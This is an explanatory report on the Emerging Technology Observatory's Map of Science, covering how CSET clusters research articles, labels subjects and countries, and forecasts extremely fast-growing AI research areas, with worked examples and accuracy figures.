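# The Emerging Technology Observatory's Map of Science: how it groups research and finds fast-growing AI topics

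## What the Map of Science is and how its clusters are built

The Map of Science is a free online tool that sorts the world's research articles into tens of thousands of small groups and shows each group's subjects, leading countries and institutions, and growth. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), publishes the tool, and CSET's data team maintains it. CSET is a think tank that Georgetown University founded in 2019. Analysts can use the map to look for fast-growing research areas, in artificial intelligence and elsewhere, without naming them in advance.

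On a desktop browser, the Map opens as a field of coloured dots. Each dot represents a research cluster, CSET's term for a group of closely linked articles. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's (ETO's) *Documentation* for the tool, a dot's colour shows the most common discipline among the cluster's articles from the past five years, and its size reflects the number published in that period. Dots sit closer together when their clusters share more citations and use more similar wording. The positions are approximate because an exact layout would need thousands of dimensions, so ETO generates several two-dimensional layouts and keeps the one that differs least from the rest.

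Analysts can filter the clusters and view the rest as dots, a downloadable table or a pooled summary. Clicking on a cluster opens a page with its key articles, most prolific authors and growth figures. Since April 2026, hovering over a dot has also shown a short title and summary, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *New update to the Map of Science*. An example search in CSET's *Map of Science Updates and User Interface Launch* shows how specific the clusters can be. CSET kept only clusters in which at least a quarter of the papers concerned AI, the United States was the most common author country and a model forecast exceptional growth. One remaining cluster, 23378, was on malware detection and malicious JavaScript.

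Dewey Murdick of CSET conceived the project, and the company SciTech Strategies developed many of its algorithms. CSET released a prototype on 6 October 2021. It had about 100,000 clusters, according to the introduction that Gary Price quoted on the library-news site infoDOCKET. ETO opened in October 2022, and CSET's *Introducing the Emerging Technology Observatory* lists an updated Map among its first three tools. After another update in December 2023, CSET's *Map of Science* (2023) page listed over 85,000 clusters.

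All of those clusters were based on citations alone. On 15 December 2025, ETO replaced them all with nearly 92,000 new ones based on both citations and text, as it announced in *Big changes to the Map of Science*. The live *Map of Science*, last updated on 15 October 2026, still uses the new set.

### The articles behind the dots

A citation network treats each article as a point and each citation as a link between two points. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney et al., 2021) gives the fullest account of CSET's early method, which is based on an idea from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn suggested identifying research communities by their communications, particularly the claims in their articles that build on claims in other articles, rather than by listing who works with whom. In a citation network, a community is a group of articles that cite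 one another far more than they cite articles outside the group.

The articles come from CSET's Merged Academic Corpus, a collection of more than 280 million publication records. It currently has four sources: the large scholarly catalogues The Lens and OpenAlex, the search service Semantic Scholar, and the preprint server arXiv. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* of the corpus still lists a fifth, the machine-learning site Papers with Code. The sources overlap heavily. CSET's *Article Linking* explains that other catalogues already cover most of arXiv, but CSET keeps it because it supplies full text.

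The mix of sources has changed over the years, which is one reason to give the date of any figure from the Map. *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends* (Probasco and Schoeberl, 2024) used 259 million publications, and its sources still included the commercial database Web of Science. Earlier versions of the Map also included a large Chinese database that CSET can no longer use.

Because the same article often appears in several sources, CSET merges duplicates before it counts anything. It first strips punctuation, accents and spaces from titles, abstracts and author surnames. It also ignores any title, abstract or DOI (the standard identifier for a publication) that occurs more than ten times, since short generic records cause false matches. CSET then treats two records as one article if they match on any two of title, abstract, reference list and DOI, or on one of those plus either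 the publication year or the author surnames. To catch near matches, it also merges records from the same year if digital fingerprints of their combined title and abstract differ in at most two places.

Under these rules, a preprint and its journal version will normally merge if they have the same title. If the title, abstract and reference list all changed, the two records may well stay separate, in which case the article will count twice. CSET chose the rules by testing variants against pairs of records that people had checked by hand.

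### From articles to clusters

The Emerging Technology Observatory's July 2026 *Documentation* for the research and patent clusters dataset outlines the current method. The notes that accompany the code, CSET's *Map of Science*, contain much of the arithmetic.

CSET first combines each article's title and abstract and uses a multilingual language model to turn the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. If the model does not cover an article's language, CSET translates the text into English beforehand. It then links each article to the ten others with the closest embeddings. About half of the records in the whole corpus have no abstract, so for many articles these links may be based on little more than a title.

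Each citation in the citation network gets a weight of 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of references in the citing article. A citation from a survey with 200 references has a weight of 0.005, while one from an article with ten references has a weight of 0.1. This weighting keeps articles with long reference lists from dominating the network.

To combine the two networks, CSET adds up all the text weights (*W*ₜ) and all the citation weights (*W*꜀) and finds the number α for which

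(1 − α)*W*ₜ = α*W*꜀.

The final weight of the link between two articles is (1 − α)*w*ₜ + α*w*꜀, where *w*ₜ and *w*꜀ are the pair's text and citation weights. The value of α makes the two signals count equally across the whole corpus. For example, if the text weights total 300 and the citation weights total 100, α is 0.75 and each network contributes 75. A single pair of articles can still be linked by citation alone or by similar wording alone. ETO's announcement describes the new clusters as articles that cite one another *and* have similar text, which is stricter than the formula requires.

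Many articles have so few links that they could land almost anywhere, and ETO found that they "throw off" the clustering. It therefore screens them out at this stage. An article stays in only if it meets one of these conditions:

- it cites at least ten other articles and is more than four years old;
- it cites at least one article, at least one article cites it, and it is more than 1,000 days old.

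CSET divides what remains into clusters with the Leiden algorithm, which looks for a division with high modularity. Modularity is the share of links that fall inside clusters minus the share expected there by chance. Suppose there are six articles, A to F. A, B and C are all linked to one another, as are D, E and F, and one more link joins C to D. If A, B and C form one cluster and D, E and F another, six of the seven links fall inside clusters. Each cluster has seven of the fourteen link-ends, so a link placed at random would have both ends in a given cluster with probability (7/14)², or 0.25. Chance alone would therefore put half of all links inside the two clusters.

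| Division of the six articles | Share of links inside clusters | Share expected by chance | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C / D, E, F | 0.857 | 0.500 | 0.357 |
| A, B / C, D, E, F | 0.714 | 0.592 | 0.122 |
| All six together | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Each article alone | 0 | 0.173 | −0.173 |

The natural division scores best. Lumping everything together keeps every link inside but earns nothing, because chance would do the same.

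Tens of millions of articles can be divided in too many ways to try them all, so the Leiden algorithm improves a division step by step. It starts with each article in its own cluster, moves articles into neighbouring clusters wherever that raises the score, splits clusters that are poorly connected, then treats each cluster as a single point and repeats. The number of clusters depends on a setting called the resolution, and CSET aims for about 100,000 at this stage. Because the fineness of the Map is a design decision, the number of clusters is not a count of the world's research topics.

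The algorithm visits articles in a partly random order, so two runs can put the same article in different clusters. CSET runs it five times and discards unstable links, but its published accounts define "unstable" differently. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* of the earlier research cluster dataset, a link is unstable if its two articles shared a cluster in fewer than three of the five runs. According to the notes with the code, CSET keeps a link if its articles shared a cluster in at least one run.

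After a final run on the cleaned network, CSET dissolves every cluster with fewer than 50 articles and moves each article to the surviving cluster it is most strongly connected to. CSET measures the strength of a connection by adding up the weights of the article's links to the cluster and scaling the sum by the square root of the cluster's size, presumably to keep the largest clusters from taking in too many articles. Finally, the articles that failed the screening join the cluster they connect to most strongly. The resulting clusters generally hold hundreds of articles, and ETO reports that on average fewer than 1% of articles switch clusters from one run to the next.

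### The 2021 build and its quality tests

The build that Rahkovsky and colleagues documented was simpler because it had no text network. They merged 382.8 million records from four databases into 237.6 million. Of these, 108.9 million were articles with at least one citation or reference. The 54.7 million articles with both a citation and a reference formed the core, and 1.4 billion citation links connected them.

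The team tried 20 resolution settings and chose the one that came closest to an average of several hundred articles per cluster. This produced 224,000 preliminary clusters, ranging from two articles to more than 20,000. The team removed clusters with fewer than 50 articles, over 40% of the total, which left 126,915. It then assigned the leftover articles to clusters in two passes, leaving out four million whose citation links were too weak. The finished set held 104.9 million articles, nearly half of which were not used to draw the cluster boundaries.

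Rahkovsky and colleagues tested the result in two ways, using ten randomly seeded clusterings for periods that began in 2005 and ended in 2014, 2015 and 2016. One test measured modularity, which averaged 0.183 with a standard deviation of only 0.0018. The other used review articles, which usually survey one coherent topic and so provide an independent check on which papers belong together. The team treated any paper with 100 to 1,000 references as a review and measured the share of those references that fell in the review's own cluster. That share averaged 24.3%, also with very little variation.

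That is far more than chance would produce with so many clusters, but about three quarters of a typical review's references were still elsewhere. A subject that specialists regard as one field is often spread over several clusters. The team warned of this, giving the control of driverless ground vehicles as an example. A trend in a single cluster may therefore reflect only part of a field.

The small spread in these scores does not show that the same articles stayed together, because two quite different divisions can have the same modularity. The team found that the accuracy of its growth forecasts for AI clusters varied widely between runs, mainly because the articles in those clusters kept changing. The later figure of under 1% does measure membership directly, but CSET achieves it partly by removing articles and links that cause disagreement. Repeatability also does not show that the articles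 in a cluster share a subject, since sorting articles by the language of their titles would be perfectly repeatable but would group articles on cardiology with articles on poetry.

ETO acknowledged that some clusters in the citation-only versions had combined "wildly different themes or subjects, simply because one happened to cite another." For example, an ecologist and a hospital economist may both cite the same statistics manual, which links their articles in a citation network even though their subjects are unrelated. Comparing the wording of articles can help distinguish such links from shared subjects, and it can also connect articles on the same subject that never cite each other. ETO added text in December 2025 for this reason. Its announcement includes no measurement of the improvement, and ETO still warns that some clusters have no obvious theme.

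### How recent work enters the clusters

The screening rule can make new topics harder to find. Both of its conditions set a minimum age, so an article less than 1,000 days old cannot influence where the cluster boundaries fall. Counting back 1,000 days from 15 December 2025 gives 21 March 2023. If the rule operated as documented, articles published after about March 2023 could only be attached to clusters that had formed without them, and a topic that emerged after that date has no cluster of its own. Its articles would either join an older, related cluster, which might then look like a fast-growing field, or scatter over several clusters and be hard to notice.

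This conclusion is an inference that ETO does not draw itself, and it is shaky for two reasons. One is the date of the last rebuild. The earlier dataset documentation gives the same age limits but places the rebuild in the summer or fall of 2025, and a September run would move the cutoff to about December 2022. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so in that case older work would have defined the clusters that contain nearly all the literature about it.

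The other, more serious doubt is that CSET mentions no minimum age in the notes with its code. It requires only that an article have a title and at least one citation or reference. The notes are brief and may leave the age filter out, or the age limits may be left over in the documentation from the citation-only method. Both sets of documentation agree on the limits, but this is weak evidence that they still apply, because the two share most of their wording.

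Someone could check whether the age rule worked as described by using the cluster data, including the articles in each cluster, that ETO published on the open repository Zenodo in July 2026. CSET dissolves small clusters before it attaches the articles that failed the screening, so every surviving cluster should contain at least 50 articles older than the cutoff. A set of clusters with only a handful of such articles would show that the rule did not work as described. Until someone does this check, it is safer to assume that the rule applied, and not to take the lack of a cluster on a recent idea as a sign that there is little research on it.

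The 2021 build set no minimum age for articles. An article needed one citation and one reference as of June 2020, so even a very new paper could help shape a cluster if someone had already cited it.

### Why clusters cannot be followed through time

ETO updates the Map in two ways. Roughly once a month, it adds new articles to the existing clusters and recalculates the statistics. These monthly updates don't create or delete clusters, and with limited exceptions older articles stay in the clusters they were in. A clustering update replaces all the clusters with new ones built from scratch. ETO released the most recent clustering update in December 2025.

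Cluster boundaries stay fixed between rebuilds, even as research changes. Rahkovsky and colleagues recognised this problem early. They expected a rebuild every three to five years, but noted that a new line of research can emerge in one to three. The growth figures on a cluster's page come from sorting its current articles by publication date. They show how many of those articles were published each year, but not whether the cluster was a recognisable field in that year, or whether it split off from another cluster or absorbed one.

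Analysts cannot track a cluster across a rebuild of the Map, because the new clusters do not correspond one-to-one with the old and their ID numbers are arbitrary. In 2024, for example, Probasco and Schoeberl showed a panel of AI researchers cluster 5167, which dealt with neural radiance fields, a technique for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from photographs. To find out how that research has fared since, an analyst would have to search the current Map by subject rather than by number and decide which of the new clusters come closest. Any difference in size may come from the new boundaries as much as from the research.

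## How clusters are described: subjects, countries and institutions

Because ID numbers are arbitrary, analysts have to find clusters by their labels. CSET generates almost all labels automatically from the records of the articles in each cluster, so gaps and errors in those records carry over to the cluster's page.

### Subjects, key phrases and titles

Each cluster has three broad disciplines, such as medicine or computer science, and three narrower fields, such as cardiology or soil science. The current scheme has 19 disciplines and 281 fields, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. CSET first scores individual articles against each subject (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024, *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*). It creates an embedding of the subject from its Wikipedia text and the academic works cited there, then measures how similar this is to the embedding of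 the article's title and abstract. Each article keeps its three highest-scoring disciplines and its three highest-scoring fields.

CSET then counts how many of the cluster's articles from the past ten years have each discipline in their top three. The three disciplines with the highest counts become the cluster's labels, and CSET picks the fields in the same way. In a made-up cluster of 200 articles on reading chest X-rays with neural networks, 190 might have medicine in their top three, 180 computer science and 70 engineering. Engineering would then be the third label, although it applies to only about a third of the articles.

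Every article gets three disciplines, even if the third fits poorly. Aiken and colleagues add that top subjects are not directly comparable, because an article whose top discipline is biology may be less relevant to biology than another article is to computer science. The labels are good for finding clusters but a poor measure of how much biology or computer science a cluster contains.

The five key phrases come from the titles and abstracts of a cluster's articles. An algorithm named YAKE extracts twenty distinctive phrases. CSET then removes common English words, and single words that already form part of a longer phrase, and keeps the five phrases that score best. Until April 2026, users had only these phrases and the ID number to work out what a cluster was about.

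Each cluster now also has a title and a one-sentence summary written by Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview. CSET gives the model the cluster's main fields, its key phrases and the titles of its top ten core articles, which are unusually well connected to the others in the cluster. A second prompt is then used to make the summary neutral and keep it short. The Emerging Technology Observatory relies on this step to reduce hallucinations (invented content), and staff check some clusters by hand. The Observatory still warns that "it is possible hallucinations could exist in the larger dataset."

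That warning deserves some weight, because the second prompt, as ETO describes it, deals with tone and length rather than accuracy. The first prompt includes no abstracts, and ten titles are a small sample of a cluster with hundreds of articles. A mixed cluster could easily get a title that suggests a single topic, so it is worth checking the title against the list of key articles before relying on it.

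A cluster's position on the Map gives a rougher clue to its subject. Neighbouring clusters are often related, but the horizontal and vertical axes have no meaning, and some unrelated clusters appear side by side because the layout is approximate.

### When a cluster counts as AI

Artificial intelligence is one of the 281 fields, but much AI research appears in medicine, engineering and other subjects. To find it, CSET also uses classifiers, which are models that predict whether an individual article belongs to a subject. It trained separate classifiers for AI, computer vision, natural language processing, robotics and cybersecurity, using arXiv articles that authors and editors had tagged by subject. CSET ran the classifiers on all articles in the corpus from 2010 onward that had an English title or abstract. Any article tagged for vision, language or robotics also gets the AI tag.

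The Map's subject filter uses these tags to select clusters. It keeps a cluster if at least 10% of the articles from the past five years have the AI tag. Rahkovsky and colleagues required more than 50% in their 2021 study and found 600 AI clusters out of 126,915.

Suppose a cluster on crop diseases has 300 articles from the past five years, and 90 of them use neural networks to spot disease in photographs of leaves. That 30% share makes it an AI cluster under the Map's rule but not under the 2021 rule. The lower threshold is better for finding where researchers are applying AI, and the higher one for studying AI as a field in its own right. Users can set their own percentage in the Map's advanced filters, so any count of "AI clusters" should include the threshold used.

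The classifiers cannot tag an article that has neither an English title nor an English abstract. In 2021, the team used a separate keyword search to cover Chinese-language articles, but ETO's current description doesn't mention one. If these articles still count towards a cluster's total, a cluster with many of them will seem less focused on AI than it is.

CSET uses a different method to identify articles on large language models and computer chips. Gemini 1.5 Flash summarises each article in one sentence, then uses the summary to classify the article as being about the development of language models, chip design and fabrication, or neither. Both subjects are now options in the Map's filter, according to ETO's *New features*. Since the first label is for the *development* of language models, a cluster on how students use chatbots would probably not qualify.

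CSET tested several of the classifiers against articles that people had labelled. Precision is the share of tagged articles that belong to the subject, and recall is the share of articles on the subject that the classifier tagged.

| Subject | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Language model development | 88% | 100% |
| Chip design and fabrication | 86% | 73% |
| Cybersecurity | 80% | 75% |
| AI safety | 73.1% | 79.8% |

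AI safety has the lowest precision, partly because people disagree about what it is. ETO defines it as research on making AI systems work as intended in real-world use, with minimal harmful side effects. The definition covers robustness to unusual or malicious inputs, explainability, alignment with human values, unwanted bias, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. It leaves out most work on privacy, purely philosophical arguments about fairness, and research on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise governments. Public policy research is also less likely to qualify. ETO deliberately made the definition broad and asks users to treat the resulting numbers as estimates.

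To build the classifier, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as AI safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of them and agreed with the first reader 75% of the time. At the accuracy shown in the table, if a body of literature contained 1,000 AI safety articles, the classifier would tag about 1,092. Of those, 798 would be correct and 294 wrong, so the total would be nearly right even though more than a quarter of the tagged articles were not about AI safety.

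The classifier's precision across the Map may be lower than in ETO's test, because ETO drew some of its test articles from conferences and workshops on safety, where relevant work is more common than in AI research as a whole. When relevant articles are rarer, false positives make up a larger share of what a classifier tags. Anyone who filters the Map for AI safety should therefore read some of a cluster's articles before calling it safety research.

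### How the Map counts countries and institutions

An article counts for a country if at least one author lists an organisation there, regardless of the author's nationality. In an example from ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics*, a professor moves from the University of Texas to the University of Tokyo. Her earlier articles still count for the United States, and her later ones count for Japan.

For each cluster, CSET uses the past five years of articles to calculate the US share, the Chinese share and the three leading countries. It uses whole counting, which gives each country full credit for a joint article. In a made-up cluster of ten articles, four have only Chinese authors, one has only American authors, four have one American and one British author each, and one has an American and a Chinese author. Whole counting credits the United States with six articles, China with five and Britain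 with four.

| Country | Whole count | Share of the ten articles | Fractional count |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6 | 60% | 3.5 |
| China | 5 | 50% | 4.5 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 40% | 2.0 |
| Total | 15 | 150% | 10.0 |

The shares add up to 150% because the five joint articles each count twice. The last column splits the credit for each article among its authors, which puts China first instead of the United States. Whole counting favours countries that collaborate a lot, so the "leading country" of a cluster may be the one that collaborates most rather than the one that did most of the work.

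CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* defends full credit on the grounds that nobody can observe how much each co-author contributed. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that ranks countries by technology, gives fractional credit instead. The choice matters in AI, where 28% of the highly cited US papers from 2021 also had Chinese authors. CSET found the United States ahead in highly cited machine learning papers from 2018 to 2022, while the Australian institute found China ahead. They also used different databases, search methods and citation cut-offs, so the counting rule may explain only part of the difference.

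To show collaboration between countries, the Map lists pairs of countries with the number of articles they share from the past ten years. The made-up cluster would have four articles for the United States and the United Kingdom and one for the United States and China. An article with authors in all three countries would add one to each of the three pairs, so the pair counts cannot be added up to get the number of international articles.

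A cluster's page also ranks institutions and authors by how many of its articles they published in the past five years, and gives the average citations per year for those articles. A university with thirty little-cited articles therefore ranks above a laboratory with ten highly cited ones. CSET does not combine the parts of an organisation, so Google Research and Google Cloud Services can appear as separate entries, which may push a large company down the list.

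The industry share is the percentage of recent articles with at least one author from a company. CSET looks up each organisation's type in ROR, a public registry of research organisations, and assigns no type to unlisted organisations. Young companies may well be missing from the registry, which would make the industry share too low, perhaps especially in fields with many start-ups.

### Missing countries and missing Chinese research

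The largest gap in the 2021 data was missing countries. Of the 104.9 million clustered articles, 40.6 million (39%) had no country, mainly because CSET's software could not work out the authors' affiliations. If 40 of a cluster's 100 articles have no country and 30 of the other 60 have a US author, the US share is 30% of all the articles but 50% of those with a known country.

ETO has since rebuilt its system for identifying organisations, and now reports that 28% of distinct organisations have no country. This does not show that the problem has shrunk, because the figure counts each organisation once, however many articles it publishes.

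Missing country data matters more because the gaps are uneven, and Chinese research has an additional one. The 2021 data included articles from 2005 onward in the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), China's largest academic database. Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023) reported that CNKI cut off some foreign access from 1 April 2023, apparently on the orders of China's security services. That December, ETO's *Introducing latest Map of Science enhancements* announced that the Map could no longer use CNKI's data. The Map still had more than 16 million publications with Chinese affiliations, but it lost many articles in Chinese.

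The Map's other sources fill only part of the gap. *Beyond openness* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) checked OpenAlex, one of those sources, against a list of 1,987 core Chinese-language journals. OpenAlex covered 37% of the journals, and only 24% of the articles in those it covered. Journal coverage ranged from 70% in biology to 8% in literature, with industrial technology at 34%. Coverage was also lower for recent years than for 2000 to 2015, which matters because the Map calculates country shares from the past five years. The Lens and Semantic Scholar may supply some of the missing articles, so these percentages do not measure the Map's own coverage.

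This leaves out a lot of research. Zhang and colleagues cite official figures showing that China's Chinese-language science journals published about 997,300 articles in 2023, while Chinese researchers published about 728,700 in journals in the Science Citation Index, a major international database.

Changes in a database's sources can also distort trends over time. Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, found that China's output in OpenAlex caught up with that of the United States by 2011 and then fell steeply until 2016. Two other large databases, Web of Science and Scopus, showed steady growth. The results differed because CNKI supplied 60–70% of OpenAlex's Chinese publications from 2003 to 2011 but almost none by 2016. If a cluster's Chinese output seems to collapse between 2011 and 2016, a change in OpenAlex's sources is a more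 likely cause than a fall in research.

The Map's comparisons between China and other countries are therefore its weakest, especially in subjects where Chinese researchers publish mostly in domestic journals. China's share and the ranks of its institutions are probably too low in those subjects. If China's share falls between a Map from before December 2023 and a later one, the loss of CNKI may be the only reason. The numbers are more reliable where Chinese researchers publish in English, since Zheng and colleagues found that OpenAlex's count of China's English-language output has closely matched those of Web of Science and Scopus since 2016. Comparisons between countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom avoid the language problem, but missing affiliations still affect them.

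The Map can no longer be used to compare funders, because ETO removed the funding data in December 2025. The data had always been sparse, and in 2021, 86.9 million of the 104.9 million clustered articles had no funder listed. Updating Rahkovsky and colleagues' study of research agencies would now require funding records from elsewhere.

### Which data are public

On its page for users of the Map, ETO still states that the underlying datasets are not public because of licensing restrictions. This is probably out of date, since the page's change log ends in April 2026 and ETO released the cluster dataset on Zenodo in July.

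The released dataset includes each cluster's articles, title, summary, subjects, key phrases, top papers, authors, organisations and countries. It omits some of what the Map displays. ETO's list of the dataset's fields does not include growth ratings, growth forecasts or AI percentages, but users can get many of these figures by downloading the table from the Map's list view.

The full Merged Academic Corpus is not public because it contains data licensed from commercial providers. But CSET (2026) publishes its subject labels for individual articles in OpenAlex. A researcher could match those labels to the articles in each cluster to recalculate many of the AI percentages and test other thresholds, at least for articles that OpenAlex covers.

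## How growth is measured and predicted

The Map uses several measures to describe each cluster's recent past, but makes only one forecast, a yes-or-no prediction of whether the cluster will grow unusually fast over the next three years. ETO announced a new forecasting model in 2026, after finding that only about one in ten of the clusters its old model flagged grew that fast.

### Measures of the recent past

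A cluster's size is the number of its articles from the past five years. Its growth rating is a percentile that compares its growth over the past three years with that of all other clusters. A cluster at the 90th percentile grew faster than 90% of the others, but the rating does not show how fast it grew. Because the rating is relative, a cluster can be in the top tenth even if research everywhere is stagnating. Small clusters can also get very high or low ratings because of a few articles. For example, a cluster that goes from five articles a year to seven in three years has grown by about 12% a year. It therefore makes sense to filter by size as well as by growth rating.

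The Emerging Technology Observatory advises caution with data from the past one to two years, because its sources take time to add new articles. The growth rating uses three years of data, so this period is a large part of it. An equal delay for all clusters would not change their ranking, but preprints probably reach the databases sooner than journal articles do. If so, AI clusters may appear to grow somewhat faster than clusters in fields that rely on journals.

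The Map's other measures are useful mainly as context. Average article age is low in new fields, but also in old ones that have recently started growing quickly. The citation rating averages the citation percentiles of articles from the past five years, so a cluster with a few highly cited papers and many rarely cited ones can score the same as a cluster of moderately cited work. The Map also counts the patents from the past ten years that cite the cluster, and gives a percentile and the share of the cluster's articles cited by at least one patent. The percentile is based on the number of articles cited by patents, so it favours large clusters. The share corrects for size, but a low share means little in a new cluster because inventors have had little time to build on its articles.

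### What counts as extreme growth

The forecast uses a stricter definition of growth, which comes from Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*. They began with publication share, which is a cluster's articles in a year divided by all articles published that year. They then found the cluster's peak year, the year of its highest share up to the time of the forecast, and calculated

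*G* = (*S*ₜ / *S*ₚ)^(1/(*t* − *p*)),

where *S*ₚ is the share in the peak year *p*, and *S*ₜ is the share in the target year *t*, three years after the forecast. Growth is extreme if *G* is above 1.08, or 8% a year.

The rule keeps a cluster that is only regaining lost share from counting as emerging. Suppose a cluster peaked two years before the forecast and five years before the target year. To qualify, its share must reach 1.08⁵, or about 1.47, times its peak. If its share has fallen by a fifth since the peak, it must grow by about 22% a year from the forecast onwards. One cluster in the 2020 paper grew by 14.8% a year after the forecast but by only 6.3% a year from its peak, so it did not qualify.

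The 8% threshold comes from business practice, not from a natural dividing line in how research develops. For about fifty years, portfolio analysts have used 10% revenue growth to separate promising markets from mature ones. The total number of publications grows by roughly 2% a year, so Klavans and colleagues reasoned that 8% growth in share corresponds to about 10% growth in articles. They also consulted users, most of whom wanted borderline opportunities included.

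Measuring growth from a cluster's peak makes a large difference. In 2021, CSET counted 50,076 clusters whose growth had averaged at least 8% a year over the previous three years, but only 4,187 with forecast extreme growth. If both counts come from that year's build of 126,915 clusters, about four in ten had recently grown "extremely" by the looser measure, which ignored earlier peaks and so included clusters that were only recovering. Clusters with more than 10% AI papers made up a larger share of the forecast group (14%) than of the past-growth group (8%).

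### The first model

Klavans and colleagues tested ten indicators and kept four. They converted each to standard deviations above or below the average cluster, then combined them into a score:

- growth stage, which is highest when the cluster is at its peak in the forecast year (weight 0.292);
- paper vitality, which is higher when more of the cluster's papers from the past ten years are recent (0.473);
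- change in reference vitality, which rises when the cluster's papers start citing newer work than they used to (0.100);
- the number of papers in the 250 top-ranked journals (0.113).

The weights came from a probit regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. The score is intended only for ranking clusters and is not a probability. The table shows how the score adds up for three computing clusters, with 2014 as the forecast year.

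| Contribution to the score | Software-defined networks | Cellular network energy efficiency | Internet of things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth stage | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Paper vitality | 2.38 | 1.95 | 2.10 |
| Change in reference vitality | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Top journals | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Total, before rounding | 3.80 | 3.25 | 3.21 |
| Actual annual growth in share | 45.9% | −1.0% | 54.8% |

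For software-defined networks, the calculation is 0.292 × 3.47 + 0.473 × 5.03 + 0.100 × 0.54 + 0.113 × 3.12 = 3.80. All three clusters were among the ten highest-scoring in computing, and eight of those ten had extreme growth. But the cellular cluster shrank, even though it scored higher than the internet of things cluster, which grew fastest of the ten. The scores could therefore help identify clusters that are likely to grow, but not predict which will grow most.

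Almost 90% of the top score comes from growth stage and paper vitality. In effect, the model predicts that a cluster will keep growing if it has many new papers and its share is at an all-time high. This is a reasonable prediction, based on the outcomes for clusters with at least 20 papers in 2013.

| Years since the peak, as of 2013 | Multiple of peak share needed by 2016 | Clusters that reached it |
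|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.26 | 17.9% |
| 1 | 1.36 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.59 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 1.85 | 0.1% |
| More than 5 | At least 2.00 | 0.03% |

The definition explains part of this pattern, since the target rises with every year since the peak. Even so, more than four fifths of clusters at their peak did not go on to extreme growth, and the model could not reliably predict when a field was about to stall. The authors considered this perhaps the biggest flaw in their approach, and wanted indicators of when researchers enter and leave a field.

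When CSET adopted the model, Rahkovsky and colleagues replaced one of its four indicators, the change in reference vitality, with a measure of how recently other papers had cited the cluster. They kept the old weight of 0.1, although Klavans and colleagues had estimated it for the original indicator. The effect was probably small because the weight was low.

### How accurate the first model was

Klavans and colleagues took their benchmark from storm forecasting. When forecasters predict a major storm three days ahead, they are right about one time in three, and they miss about half of all major storms. If there are 100 storms, that means 50 correct warnings, 50 misses and 100 false alarms. The critical success index divides the correct warnings by the sum of all three, which gives 50/(50 + 50 + 100), or 25%. FUSE, a forecasting programme that the US intelligence community's research agency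 ran from 2011 to 2017, had adopted this standard because analysts could easily understand it.

The model met the benchmark in six of nine broad fields, and computing was one of its best. The team tested its 2014 forecasts on an older and a newer set of clusters, both built from the Scopus database.

| Computing clusters, 2014 forecasts | Older set | Newer set |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that grew extremely | 5.3% | 7.8% |
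| Precision | 42.9% | 48.2% |
| Recall | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| Critical success index | about 35% | about 41% |

A flagged cluster in the older set was about eight times as likely to grow extremely as a computing cluster picked at random.

These tests were easier than real forecasting. The team had estimated the weights using outcomes from the older set, including those for 2014. The newer set avoided that problem, but its cluster boundaries reflected papers published after 2014. In both sets, the team flagged 1.5 times as many clusters as actually grew, and nobody could know in advance how many would grow. It also left out clusters with fewer than 20 papers in the forecast year. With those included, the index never reached 25% in either set.

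The model did worse on CSET's own data. Rahkovsky and colleagues tested it on three past periods, with nine versions of the clusters for each, and the index averaged only 0.17. They attributed the drop to sparser citation links in the merged databases, which made the clusters less distinct. The average for AI clusters was 0.19, but individual results ranged from 0.08 to 0.43. For the live forecast, the team flagged the 2,000 highest-scoring of 55,975 eligible clusters, including 161 on AI.

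The model performed even worse in real use, where it "proved to only have about a 10% precision," according to ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*. The critical success index divides correct flags by all flags plus misses, so it can't exceed precision. It was therefore at most about 0.10 in real use, compared with 0.17 in the back-test. ETO doesn't explain the drop, but the pandemic's disruption of publishing and later changes to CSET's data sources may both have contributed.

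Whether 10% is a poor result depends on how common extreme growth is. Klavans and colleagues put it at about 1.5% of clusters, which would make the model almost seven times better than chance, but that figure appears to include clusters too small for the model to flag. Of the 27,302 clusters in their 2013 data that met a size requirement similar to that of CSET's model, 4.3% grew extremely. This is the fairer comparison, and it suggests that the flags were a little over twice as good as chance. ETO puts the share of extreme growers in its new training data at just under 9%. By that measure, 10% would be hardly better than chance, but the training data come from different clusters and years.

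*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Gracia's detector of growing medical topics, whose details are unpublished, picked 120 topics, of which 85 grew fast. The same number of random picks would have found 1.8 fast growers if drawn from all topics, or 26.7 if drawn from the detector's shortlist. The detector therefore found 47 times as many as chance by the first comparison and about three times as many by the second. Gracia argues for the second because it shows whether the final ranking adds anything to the initial selection.

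Few published forecasts are later scored. Klavans and colleagues listed ten AI clusters in which they expected extreme growth after 2018, including generative adversarial networks, few-shot learning and hate speech detection. They planned to score the list once they had data through 2021, but Gracia searched for the results and found none. The closest Gracia found to a scored forecast was by Khanbayov and Kurban, who fixed their criteria on data from 2017 to 2021 and tested them on 2023 to 2025. Their precision was 27%, twice the 13.5% expected by chance.

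### The neural network

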